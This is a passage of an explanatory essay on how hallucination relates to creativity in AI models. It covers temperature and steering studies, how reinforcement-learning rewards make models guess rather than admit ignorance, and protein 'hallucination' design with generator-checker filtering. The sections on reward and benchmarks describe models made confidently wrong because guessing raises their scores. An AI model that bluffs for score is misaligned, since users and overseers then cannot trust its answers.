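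On this explanation, the component contributes to both stories and errors, as the experiments found, but neither requires the model to leave its training distribution. "Italy" was already a likely answer, and a model can learn from its corpus to avoid obvious choices, since human storytellers avoid them too.

The experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right because they did not measure distance from the training data. A story can score high on surprise just by following a stock sentence about petrol with a stock sentence about the sea. Measuring this distance would require a model whose training corpus is public, such as OLMo. Researchers could steer the model towards creativity and check whether its stories and wrong answers then contained combinations that were rarer in the corpus.

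Steering can also change more than its target. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that methods for steering models away from hallucinating about pictures also changed the length and wording of the output and made the model more likely to stop early. A shorter description is less likely to mention an object that is not in the picture. Glazer and colleagues found almost no change in answer length after ablation, but a general change in word choice is harder to rule out.

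### Variety and error at higher temperatures

Creativity and error can also rise together when nobody has altered the model's components. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, tested four Llama models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters on 856 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each with at least three accepted answers. They drew 50 answers to every question at the final layer, and did the same at earlier layers using a technique that lets a model answer before all its layers have run. Their hallucination score is the share of wrong answers, and their creativity score is the number of correct answers that differ in meaning.

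Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased both scores. We would expect this from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gives the usual correct answer a probability of 90%, two other correct answers 2% each and six wrong answers 1% each.

| | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 0.3% | 6% |
| Different correct answers expected in 50 draws | 1.2 | 2.3 |

A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common whether they are right or wrong, so no special link between creativity and falsehood is needed to explain the result. Lower temperature, which moves the output away from the learned probabilities, was associated with fewer errors, as it was for invented package names.

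He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of creativity is narrow. In TriviaQA, the accepted answers to a question are often different names for the same thing, so a model can score well on creativity by varying its wording. They also report that larger models were more creative and more prone to hallucinate, with the 13-billion-parameter model highest on both. But that model is from the older Llama 2 series, while two of the smaller ones are from the Llama 3 series, so its age could also matter. Among models that write programs, those that wrote the best code made up the fewest packages.

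He and colleagues also combined the two scores, weighting creativity and accuracy equally, to find the layer with the best balance. It was layer 8 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and layer 30 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The amount of accuracy a model loses for a given gain in variety therefore differs from layer to layer, even though errors and variety generally rise together.

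A test of scientific invention gave a similar result for temperature. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents HIC-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in ten fields. One task is to design a transport system that uses quantum levitation. Two language models scored the answers, which were limited to 70 tokens. The paper calls an answer an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. It calls an answer a "defective hallucination" if it contradicts science, makes false claims or fails to address the task.

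Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 reduced both kinds in all five models that allowed the change. For GPT-4o, the intelligent share fell from 9.6% to 7.1% and the defective share from 1.3% to 0.6%.

### New ideas that are not false

An intelligent hallucination, as defined, need not be false. One example proposes an array of gyroscopes, with machine learning to filter out noise, for very precise navigation. The reviewer called it a hallucination because current technology cannot fully achieve such precision, but a proposal for something nobody can build yet is not a false statement. A defective answer need not be false either. One model, asked for a transport technology based on quantum levitation, recommended working with local governments, which may be good advice but does not answer the question.

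Human experts checked 600 answers about artificial intelligence and agreed with about 85% of those the judging models had labelled intelligent hallucinations and 96% of those labelled defective. The judging models therefore applied the labels fairly consistently, but the labels only separated good proposals from poor answers.

Someone who thinks hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution might welcome this and reply that trivia errors are the wrong hallucinations to study. *Position: Reframing Hallucination*, a 2026 paper, makes this case, arguing that tests based on exact answers penalise every deviation from the training distribution and so suppress the exploration needed for innovation. It distinguishes noise that contradicts the facts from output that is "factually novel", and proposes that valuable hallucinations follow paths through a model's internal space that look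 like errors only when compared with established knowledge.

Experiments can measure how much of a model's unverifiable output is valuable, and the 4.7% share of creative synthesis in *Beyond Noise* is one such measurement. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-max derived the invented concepts from 450 existing ones in communications engineering, electromagnetics and artificial intelligence. Eight members of the research team rated 360 of the new concepts without knowing which method had produced them. Each concept received three ratings from 1 to 5 for novelty and for plausibility.

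| Average rating | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and plausibility both at least 4 ("creative synthesis") | 17 | 4.7% |
| Novelty at least 4, plausibility below 4 ("groundless fabrication") | 64 | 17.8% |
| Novelty below 4 | 279 | 77.5% |

About one in five of the highly novel concepts was also plausible. Only 6 of the 81 met a stricter plausibility threshold of 4.5. The fields with the most novel concepts also tended to have less plausible ones, which suggests that the models produced more plausible concepts when they stayed close to what they started from.

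The plausible concepts are mostly familiar methods joined by an analogy. For example, "Neural MIMO Networks" treats a radio system's many antennas, which handle separate streams of data in parallel, like a layer of a neural network. The fabrications include "Quantum Entanglement Communication Codes", which supposedly use entanglement to correct errors instantly. Sending information this way is physically impossible, so the claim is false rather than unverifiable. The plausible concepts differ from the fabrications in whether the analogy is consistent with what people already know.

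In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a model could produce real ideas that came after its training. They collected 20 concepts published in 2024 or later that combine communications with artificial intelligence, and split each into its two parent ideas. They had GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, combine the parents in all 400 possible pairs. GPT-4o rated 17 of the 20 concepts generated from the correct pairs as matching the real ones.

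This is good evidence that a model can produce a real idea its corpus did not contain. But the researchers supplied the two ideas to combine, and choosing them is often the hard part of an invention. The concepts that matched nothing in the list still averaged 3.23 out of 4 for plausibility, so the score would be little help in finding the 17. An engineer who knew both parent ideas could have made the same combinations, so they are new to the corpus but quite ordinary for the process that produced it.

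### Whether the two can be pulled apart

In the same benchmark where temperature moved good and bad answers together, changing the prompt moved them in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues first asked for new, valuable, feasible and logically rigorous ideas, then dropped the demands for feasibility and rigour.

| Model | Intelligent share, strict → relaxed | Defective share, strict → relaxed |
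|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% → 18.6% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% → 71.1% | 1.2% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% → 6.3% | 8.7% → 4.5% |

The other three models changed in the same way. The average feasibility score fell in every model, but an intelligent hallucination needs only a 3 for feasibility, so the lower scores rarely disqualified an answer. Giving the models reference material reduced both the defective and the intelligent share in all six.

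In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether a model that hallucinates less becomes duller, as Parakhin's remark implied, or more creative. They applied three established methods for reducing hallucination to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In *Chain of Verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to check it, then revises the draft. *DoLa* compares the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours the words that gained probability in between. *Retrieval* adds relevant documents to the prompt.

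One test had 199 programming problems that ruled out more and more of the usual techniques. Its originality score was the share of techniques in a model's program that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The other was the CS4 story test, scored by how varied the word sequences were.

| Method | Originality of programs | Variety in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Mostly higher, by up to 12.5% | 2% to 8% higher |
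| DoLa | Mostly lower, by up to 2.5% | 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues expected all three methods to reduce creativity. The results for DoLa support Parakhin's prediction, while those for Chain of Verification support the opposite prediction. The methods hardly affected whether programs were correct or how well stories met their constraints.

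However, they did not measure hallucinations. They relied on the methods' reputation for reducing hallucinations, so nobody knows whether Chain of Verification made these models both more accurate and more original. The originality score also counts techniques in programs that do not work. Most effects are only a few per cent, and the effect of Chain of Verification on Mistral's programs ranged from a small loss to a small gain.

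To explain DoLa's effect, the researchers looked for layers whose activity predicted that a program would be original, and found them mainly early in the network. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer, which may remove some of what makes the output original. When they strengthened the five most predictive layers and weakened the five least predictive ones, originality rose in Llama and Qwen without loss of correctness. Glazer and colleagues list corrected answers for components in layers 10 to 17, nearer the middle. The two groups measured creativity differently, so they may have found different things.

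Glazer and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how current models are built, while He and colleagues think it follows naturally from how models generate text. Yang and colleagues think creativity and correctness can improve together, and Banerjee and colleagues think the outcome depends on the method. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group changed. Temperature and steering affect every word in the same way, whatever the task, so they favour unlikely words in a quiz as much as in a story. A prompt can specify the task, and a verification step lets the model generate freely before it checks the result. Jiang and colleagues recommended a similar division in 2024, with one phase to produce hallucinations and another to assess and refine them.

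Shared components are compatible with this. Avoiding the obvious is useful when writing a story about petrol but harmful when answering a question about the World Cup, and a model could learn to do it only when the task calls for it. Glazer and colleagues suggest something similar for future models, such as sending creative and factual requests through different parts of the network. Their steering experiment could not test this, because it added the same vector to the model's activity for both tasks.

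## Models changed by reinforcement learning

Developers now apply a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. It changes a model's weights permanently, whereas steering shifts the model only while the software keeps adding a vector. Reinforcement learning therefore allows the most literal test of the departure reading, which predicts that a model will hallucinate more the further this training moves it.

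### Measuring how far a model has moved

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person or a program gives each one a numerical *reward*. The training then makes highly rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. The usual measure of the resulting shift is the *KL divergence*,

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y)/old(y))

where new(y) and old(y) are the probabilities of an answer y after and before training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The same sum gave the extra loss from a poor fixed guess about the harbour's catches.

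Developers often subtract β times this number from the reward, so that the model does not drift too far in pursuit of a high score. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to

old(y) × e^(R/β)

where R is the answer's average reward.

Suppose a model has no information about some questions with four options each. Before training, it guesses half of the time and says "I don't know" the other half. A guess is right one time in four. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing has an average reward of 0.25. With β also at 0.25, guessing gains a factor of e¹, or 2.72, and its probability rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The divergence is

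0.73 × ln(0.73/0.50) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.50) ≈ 0.11

If wrong answers cost a point instead, the average reward for guessing is 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5, and the model learns to decline.

| | Guesses | "I don't know" | False answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Wrong answers score 0 | 73% | 27% | 55% | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers score −1 | 12% | 88% | 9% | 0.33 |

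The second reward moves the model three times as far as the first, measured by KL divergence, and removes about three quarters of its false answers. KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not whether the model moves towards guessing or declining to answer. The likelihood ratio for a false answer is about 1.5 for the first shift, which makes false answers more likely, and 0.24 for the second, which makes them less likely.

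### Why a guess pays

Most tests of language models grade like the first reward. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with p at 1/365, is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

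They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. One of Kang and colleagues' reward schemes followed the same rule, with a threshold of 60%.

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing. They add that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise a model's score when the search finds nothing.

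This arithmetic shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects real models. Developers could also train on rewards very different from the scores in public benchmarks.

### Reasoning models on questions about people

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI (2025) states that it trains this series with large-scale reinforcement learning on the written reasoning. The company tested both models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers, for its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a document about the models' safety. Willison (2025) reproduces the results, which include the earlier reasoning model o1. The last two rows below are calculated from these results, assuming that both published figures are shares of all the questions.

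| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither right nor hallucinated | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Hallucinated, among questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

On this reading, o3 gave more right answers than o1 and twice as many false ones, because it declined to answer far less often. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world, and the last row fits that explanation. When o4-mini did not have the right answer, it made one up about as often as o3 did, but it lacked the right answer more often.

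These figures became the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning increases hallucination. However, o1 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it hallucinated less than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models outside the reasoning series. The news article *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives their PersonQA rates as 30% and 19%, respectively. Successive models can also differ in size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Willison doubted that the rise from o1 to o3 deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had shared so little about the test.

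Hallucination rates also depend on the test. When models summarised about 1,000 public documents, the reasoning model o3-mini hallucinated in 0.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. A model has little need to guess when summarising, because the facts are in the prompt.

### Problems with no answer

A fairer test compares the same model before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four openly available models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer.

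In one of these problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the information about where the list begins. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems.

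If any other reply to an unanswerable problem counts as a hallucination, the rate was 70% at the start, 92% after the ordinary training and 15% after the mixed training. Relative to the start, the likelihood ratios are about 1.3 for the ordinary training and 0.2 for the mixed training. Both versions started from the same model and were trained with the same algorithm on mostly the same problems, so the difference lies in what the training rewarded.

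The mixed training lowered accuracy on some problem sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was unchanged on one set of solvable problems but fell from 90% to 85% on another, and one of the other models lost ten points on a set of 40 contest problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Part of the loss may come from mistakes in the data. A language model had written the unanswerable versions, and only 87% of those the researchers checked were correct. Some of the incorrect ones could still be solved, so the training rewarded the models for declining to answer solvable problems.

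The mixed training also changed how models answered questions outside mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the time, compared with 9% after the ordinary training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish this, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, and a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well on the unanswerable ones.

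Reinforcement learning can also make generated images worse or better. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased visual hallucinations in flow-based models, close relatives of diffusion models. One cause was that the feedback concentrated on local details, which resembles the locality behind three-legged trousers. A reinforcement learning method that balanced feedback on fine and coarse features reduced high-level hallucinations by 38%.

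### Overconfidence and error

After reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities matched reality less well than they had before. This loss of calibration is different from an increase in errors, so it may support the departure reading less than it seems to.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and each is right that often over many such questions. If the model draws its answer from these probabilities, it is right

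0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42%

of the time. Now suppose that reinforcement learning puts all the probability on the first option. The model is then completely confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, which is poor calibration. Yet its false answers have fallen from 58% to 40%. The harm is that its probabilities no longer distinguish a strong answer from a weak one. Semantic entropy would be zero for every question, so it could not flag the errors.

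Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Models learn such errors from the pretraining corpus, so training has to move the model away from what it learned there to correct them.

### Current models

The best current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, reports two measures:

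accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The second denominator also includes partly right answers and questions the model declined to answer. If a model gets half of the questions right, a hallucination rate of 92% therefore means that 46% of all its responses are false, not 92%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong, or roughly 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable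 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Neither the newer Claude Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is in the top three on any of these measures.

A model can also improve its accuracy and hallucination rate at the same time. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher. Models have improved quickly since the test began. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version is harder for most models because the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

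Developers' own results are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, which are not typical of ordinary use. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the card does not always properly explain its evaluations. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on a multilingual test of facts. The model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, the lowest error rate among the models compared.

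None of these figures includes a measure of how far training moved each model from its pretrained version, so they cannot show that a model with a low rate moved less. The experiments with unanswerable problems suggest that it may instead have moved in a different direction.

### Does a larger shift cause more errors?

Experiments with supervised finetuning, which trains a model on supplied answers instead of rewards, come closer to testing the size of a shift. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, finetuned small language models on 8,000 facts that the models already had and 8,000 that they lacked. They then tested each model on other facts that it had consistently got right before finetuning.

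In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these other facts reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training contained only familiar facts.

The researchers next added a KL penalty, which kept the model's output probabilities close to those of a copy saved after a first round of training on familiar facts. The loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. This supports the departure reading, since limiting the shift in the model's output prevented most of the new errors.

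But this study's definition of hallucination favours that result. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before finetuning, so an unchanged model cannot hallucinate by this definition, even if it often invents facts such as birthdays.

The kind of change also mattered more than the number of new facts. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but never by more than 4 points when the names were codes.

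After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model may also place Milan there. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as an associative memory, much like Hopfield's. Learning a new fact changes the answers for other names in proportion to how similar their internal representations are, so "Bergadena", which is represented much like a real city, affects the answers for real cities more than a random code does. The explanation also distinguishes these errors from guessing that training has rewarded, since the name-like places and the random codes trained the model to answer unfamiliar questions equally often, but only the name-like places did much damage.

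A more realistic experiment used 15,000 examples of people's instructions with suitable responses. In this experiment, the researchers could compare the finetuned models with the original model on facts the original had learned.

| Model | Correct answers to factual questions |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 82.0% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 79.5% |
| Finetuning with the KL penalty | 85.2% |
| Finetuning only the attention layers | 86.0% |

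Two of the three finetuned models answered more questions correctly than the original. The KL penalty limited how far the finetuned models moved from a lightly finetuned copy, not from the original, so a low penalty does not mean that a model stayed close to the original pretrained model. The result supports preventing changes that damage what a model has learned, but not preventing all change.

A direct test would be to train copies of one pretrained model with different rewards for guessing and declining, stop each at the same KL divergence from the original, and compare their hallucination rates. If only the size of the shift mattered, the rates would be similar. The two-answer example predicts that they would differ widely. Researchers would also need to check whether the copies produced anything new, because a chat model pushed away from its usual behaviour can repeat its training text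 word for word.

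## Hallucinated proteins and machine-found proofs

Biologists who design proteins and mathematicians who look for proofs want results that aren't in any training set, and they can check what they get. They can therefore measure novelty and correctness separately, which is hard to do for stories. Biologists call one successful method of designing proteins "hallucination."

### Searching for a protein

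A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Living things use 20 main kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, points out that evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of them. A random chain would almost certainly not fold into a definite shape.

In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues found new proteins with trRosetta, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The network assigns probabilities to the possible distances and angles between each pair of amino acids. These predictions are sharp for natural proteins and vague for random chains. The researchers ran the network in reverse, much as Google's DeepDream alters a picture until an image network detects a face in it more strongly.

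The search for each protein had five steps:

1. The software starts with a random chain of 100 amino acids.
2. It picks one position at random and puts a different amino acid there.
3. The network predicts the shape of the new chain, and the software scores the prediction.
4. The software keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes also if it falls.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has tried 40,000 changes.

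The score is

F = KL(prediction ‖ background) − KL(composition ‖ natural composition)

where KL is the same divergence that measures how far reinforcement learning has moved a model. The background comes from a second network that was trained on the same proteins without their sequences, so it can only predict typical distances. Suppose it gives 25% to each of four possible distances. A prediction with the same four probabilities has a divergence of 0, and one that gives 85% to one distance and 5% to each of the others has a divergence of 0.80. The second term subtracts a penalty if the chain uses the 20 amino acids in unnatural proportions.

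If a change lowers the score, the software keeps it with probability

e^((new F − old F)/T)

where T starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by 0.05 has a 61% chance of surviving at the start, but only a 0.03% chance after 20,000 steps. The search can therefore get out of dead ends early on and settle on a good chain later.

The network's weights stay the same throughout, and only the input changes. It starts as a random chain unlike the natural proteins in the training data. By the end, the network's predictions for the chain are about as sharp as for a natural protein, so by that measure the search moves towards the training data.

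### From 2,000 designs to three structures

The researchers ran the search 2,000 times, made some of the resulting proteins in bacteria, and tested them.

| Stage | Proteins |
|---|---|
| Generated by the search | 2,000 |
| Picked for high scores from the 30 largest groups of similar shapes | 297 |
| Kept after inspection by eye, then made in bacteria | 129 |
| Soluble as single molecules or small clusters, with a spectrum that fits the predicted shape | 27 |
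| Melting only above 70 °C | 21 |
| Detailed structure determined | 3 |

About 21% of the proteins made in the laboratory passed the main test. The rate for all 2,000 designs would probably be lower, because the researchers had removed designs with visible faults such as internal holes. The test is also coarse, because the spectrum shows roughly how much of a protein consists of coils and flat sheets, but not where each atom is.

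The three detailed structures are stronger evidence. In two of them, the backbone was on average 1.8 and 2.5 ångströms from its predicted position, less than the usual 3.8 ångströms between neighbouring amino acids. The third differed by 3.7 ångströms overall, but each half matched its prediction more closely.

### What a design can be wrong about

When a model gives a false birthday, it makes a false claim about the world. A sequence of amino acids is more like a recipe, which is neither true nor false. But the network also predicts that the sequence will fold into a certain shape, and that prediction can be false.

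In the sense used for language models, only the failed predictions would be hallucinations. Up to 102 of the 129 predictions were wrong, although some of these proteins may have failed because the bacteria could not make them or because they clumped together. The 27 successes would not count as hallucinations, so protein hallucination is not a case of falsehoods turning out to be useful. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' formula for discoveries and hallucinations, γ was about 0.21, or roughly one discovery for every four failures.

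In the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko describes the results as "just what a computer dreams up". The researchers did not steer the search towards any particular shape, but the score favoured sharp predictions and a natural mix of amino acids.

### How far the designs are from known proteins

Biologists compare sequences using an *E-value*, the number of equally good matches expected by chance in the database searched. A value below about 0.001 usually suggests that two proteins are related. The closest natural matches to the 2,000 hallucinated proteins had a median E-value of 0.17. Chance alone would produce a match this good about once in six searches, so the typical design has no recognisable natural relative.

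The method mostly found new sequences for familiar kinds of shape. The *TM-score* compares two protein structures on a scale from 0 to 1, and biologists usually take a value above 0.5 to mean the same overall fold. The hallucinated structures had an average score of 0.78 against their closest match among known proteins.

As a group, the designs still differ from natural proteins. They have longer, more regular coils and sheets and fewer loose loops, and they resemble one another more than they resemble natural proteins. Anishchenko and colleagues compare them to the idealised proteins that human experts design using physics. The closest known match for one of the three detailed structures was Top7, a protein designed by people.

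Whether the designs are outside the source distribution therefore depends on which distribution is the source. Evolution was very unlikely to produce them, but they are quite ordinary among chains that fold. The network learned the rules of folding well enough to apply them to sequences that evolution had not produced. The theorem that new statements are almost always false assumes that the data contain no such rules.

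One of the faults also came from the training data. Many of the designs stuck together in pairs or small clusters, although the researchers had modelled them as single molecules. The designs had water-repelling patches on their surfaces, like those where natural proteins attach to each other. The network had probably learned to include these patches from natural proteins that work in groups. When the researchers replaced the patches in some of the designs, those proteins stayed separate. This error resembles the harbour model's copy of the clerk's mistake, because the network reproduced something from its training data in the wrong place.

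If distance from known proteins caused failure, designs with new folds should fail more often. *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds through de novo design* tested this with 60 proteins whose folds were unknown in nature, designed from blueprints rather than by hallucination. Of these, 28 folded, a success rate as high as in earlier work on folds that are common in nature. The likelihood ratio for a failed design is therefore near 1, though a comparison between separate studies can't rule out a small effect.

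Later hallucinated proteins matched their predicted structures more closely and were more unusual. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, 2022) designed proteins made of several identical chains, including rings of up to 1,550 amino acids. Seven crystal structures differed from the predictions by a median of only 0.6 ångströms, yet were considerably different from all previously solved structures.

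### Confidence is not enough

A search for sequences that make a network confident can also find ones that exploit its mistakes. Similar methods can alter an image of a digit until a network misreads it. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, researchers used hallucination to build a new protein around the working part of an enzyme. Bacteria given the original hallucinated sequence produced no readily detectable protein. The researchers then redesigned the sequence with ProteinMPNN, a second network introduced by Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. Six of eight sequences from the later rounds of redesign produced protein.

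BindCraft, a more recent method, combines hallucination with redesign and several filters to design *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. It starts from a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2, a more accurate successor to networks like trRosetta, to predict how the binder and the target fit together. It can then calculate which changes to the sequence would raise AlphaFold2's confidence, instead of trying changes at random.

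ProteinMPNN or a variant then redesigns the parts of the binder that do not touch the target. In the last stage, described in *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, a different version of AlphaFold2 predicts the result again. This version was trained only on single proteins, so it provides a partly independent check.

According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, between 10% and 100% of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* gives success rates generally below 1% or even 0.01% for earlier methods.

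Language models can now run much of this work. Anthropic had its Claude models research 16 targets, install and run openly available design programs, and deliver 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and got interpretable results for 15 targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) attached to their target, as did 49% of the designs that the models had ranked first.

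### What a checker changes

Generating candidates and then checking them is an old idea, and Thaler's Creativity Machine also had a generator and a critic. How much the second step helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of candidates that are true (or that work), s the share of true candidates that the check accepts, and f the share of false candidates that it wrongly accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are true is then

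p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, where passing the check multiplies a candidate's odds of being true by s/f. The table assumes that the check accepts 80% of true candidates.

| True share before checking | After a check with f = 5% | With f = 0.5% | With f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 14% | 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 100% |

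When true candidates are rare, a check that wrongly accepts only one false candidate in 20 still accepts more false candidates than true ones.

Filters for protein designs are useful but imperfect. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that filtering designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar network raised the success rate nearly tenfold. For example, to raise the rate from 1% to 10%, a filter that keeps 80% of the working designs must reject about 93% of the others. A stricter threshold lets fewer failures through but usually also rejects more working designs. In *AlphaDesign*, 39.1% of the shorter binders passed a standard computer test, but only 6% passed a stricter one.

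Some checks add little. Anishchenko and colleagues also ran their 129 designs through Rosetta, a physics-based program they had not used in the design process. For 82 of the designs, the lowest-energy shape was close to the predicted one. Only 27 of the 129 designs worked in the laboratory, so testing just those 82 would have raised the success rate from 21% to at most 33%.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that 1% of the candidates are true, and that each check accepts 80% of the true candidates (s) and 5% of the false ones (f). After one check, 14% of the accepted candidates are true. A second, independent check raises this to 72%, but one that makes exactly the same mistakes leaves it at 14%. This is a concern for hallucinated binders, because the network that guides the search often helps to filter the results. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein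 Design* mentions this overlap as a possible reason why hallucination methods have outperformed rival methods. A laboratory test avoids the problem because the search cannot optimise against it.

Checking also moves a system's output away from what its generator learned. In the last row of the table, with f at 5%, the check accepts 20 of every 100 candidates, 16 of them true. The share of false outputs falls from 80% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If the check always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.20), or 1.61. That is about five times the shift in the earlier example where a reward taught a model to say "I don't know". The check does not change how new the accepted candidates are relative to the corpus.

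However, a checker cannot find a truth that the generator never produces. On average, it takes 1/(p × s) candidates to get one true result through the check. That is about 6 when p is 20% and 456 when p is 1 in 365, as it is for a guessed birthday. If random chains of amino acids were the only candidates, even a perfect test would be useless in practice. The generator has to raise p, which it does by learning the patterns that true examples share.

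### FunSearch and the cap set problem

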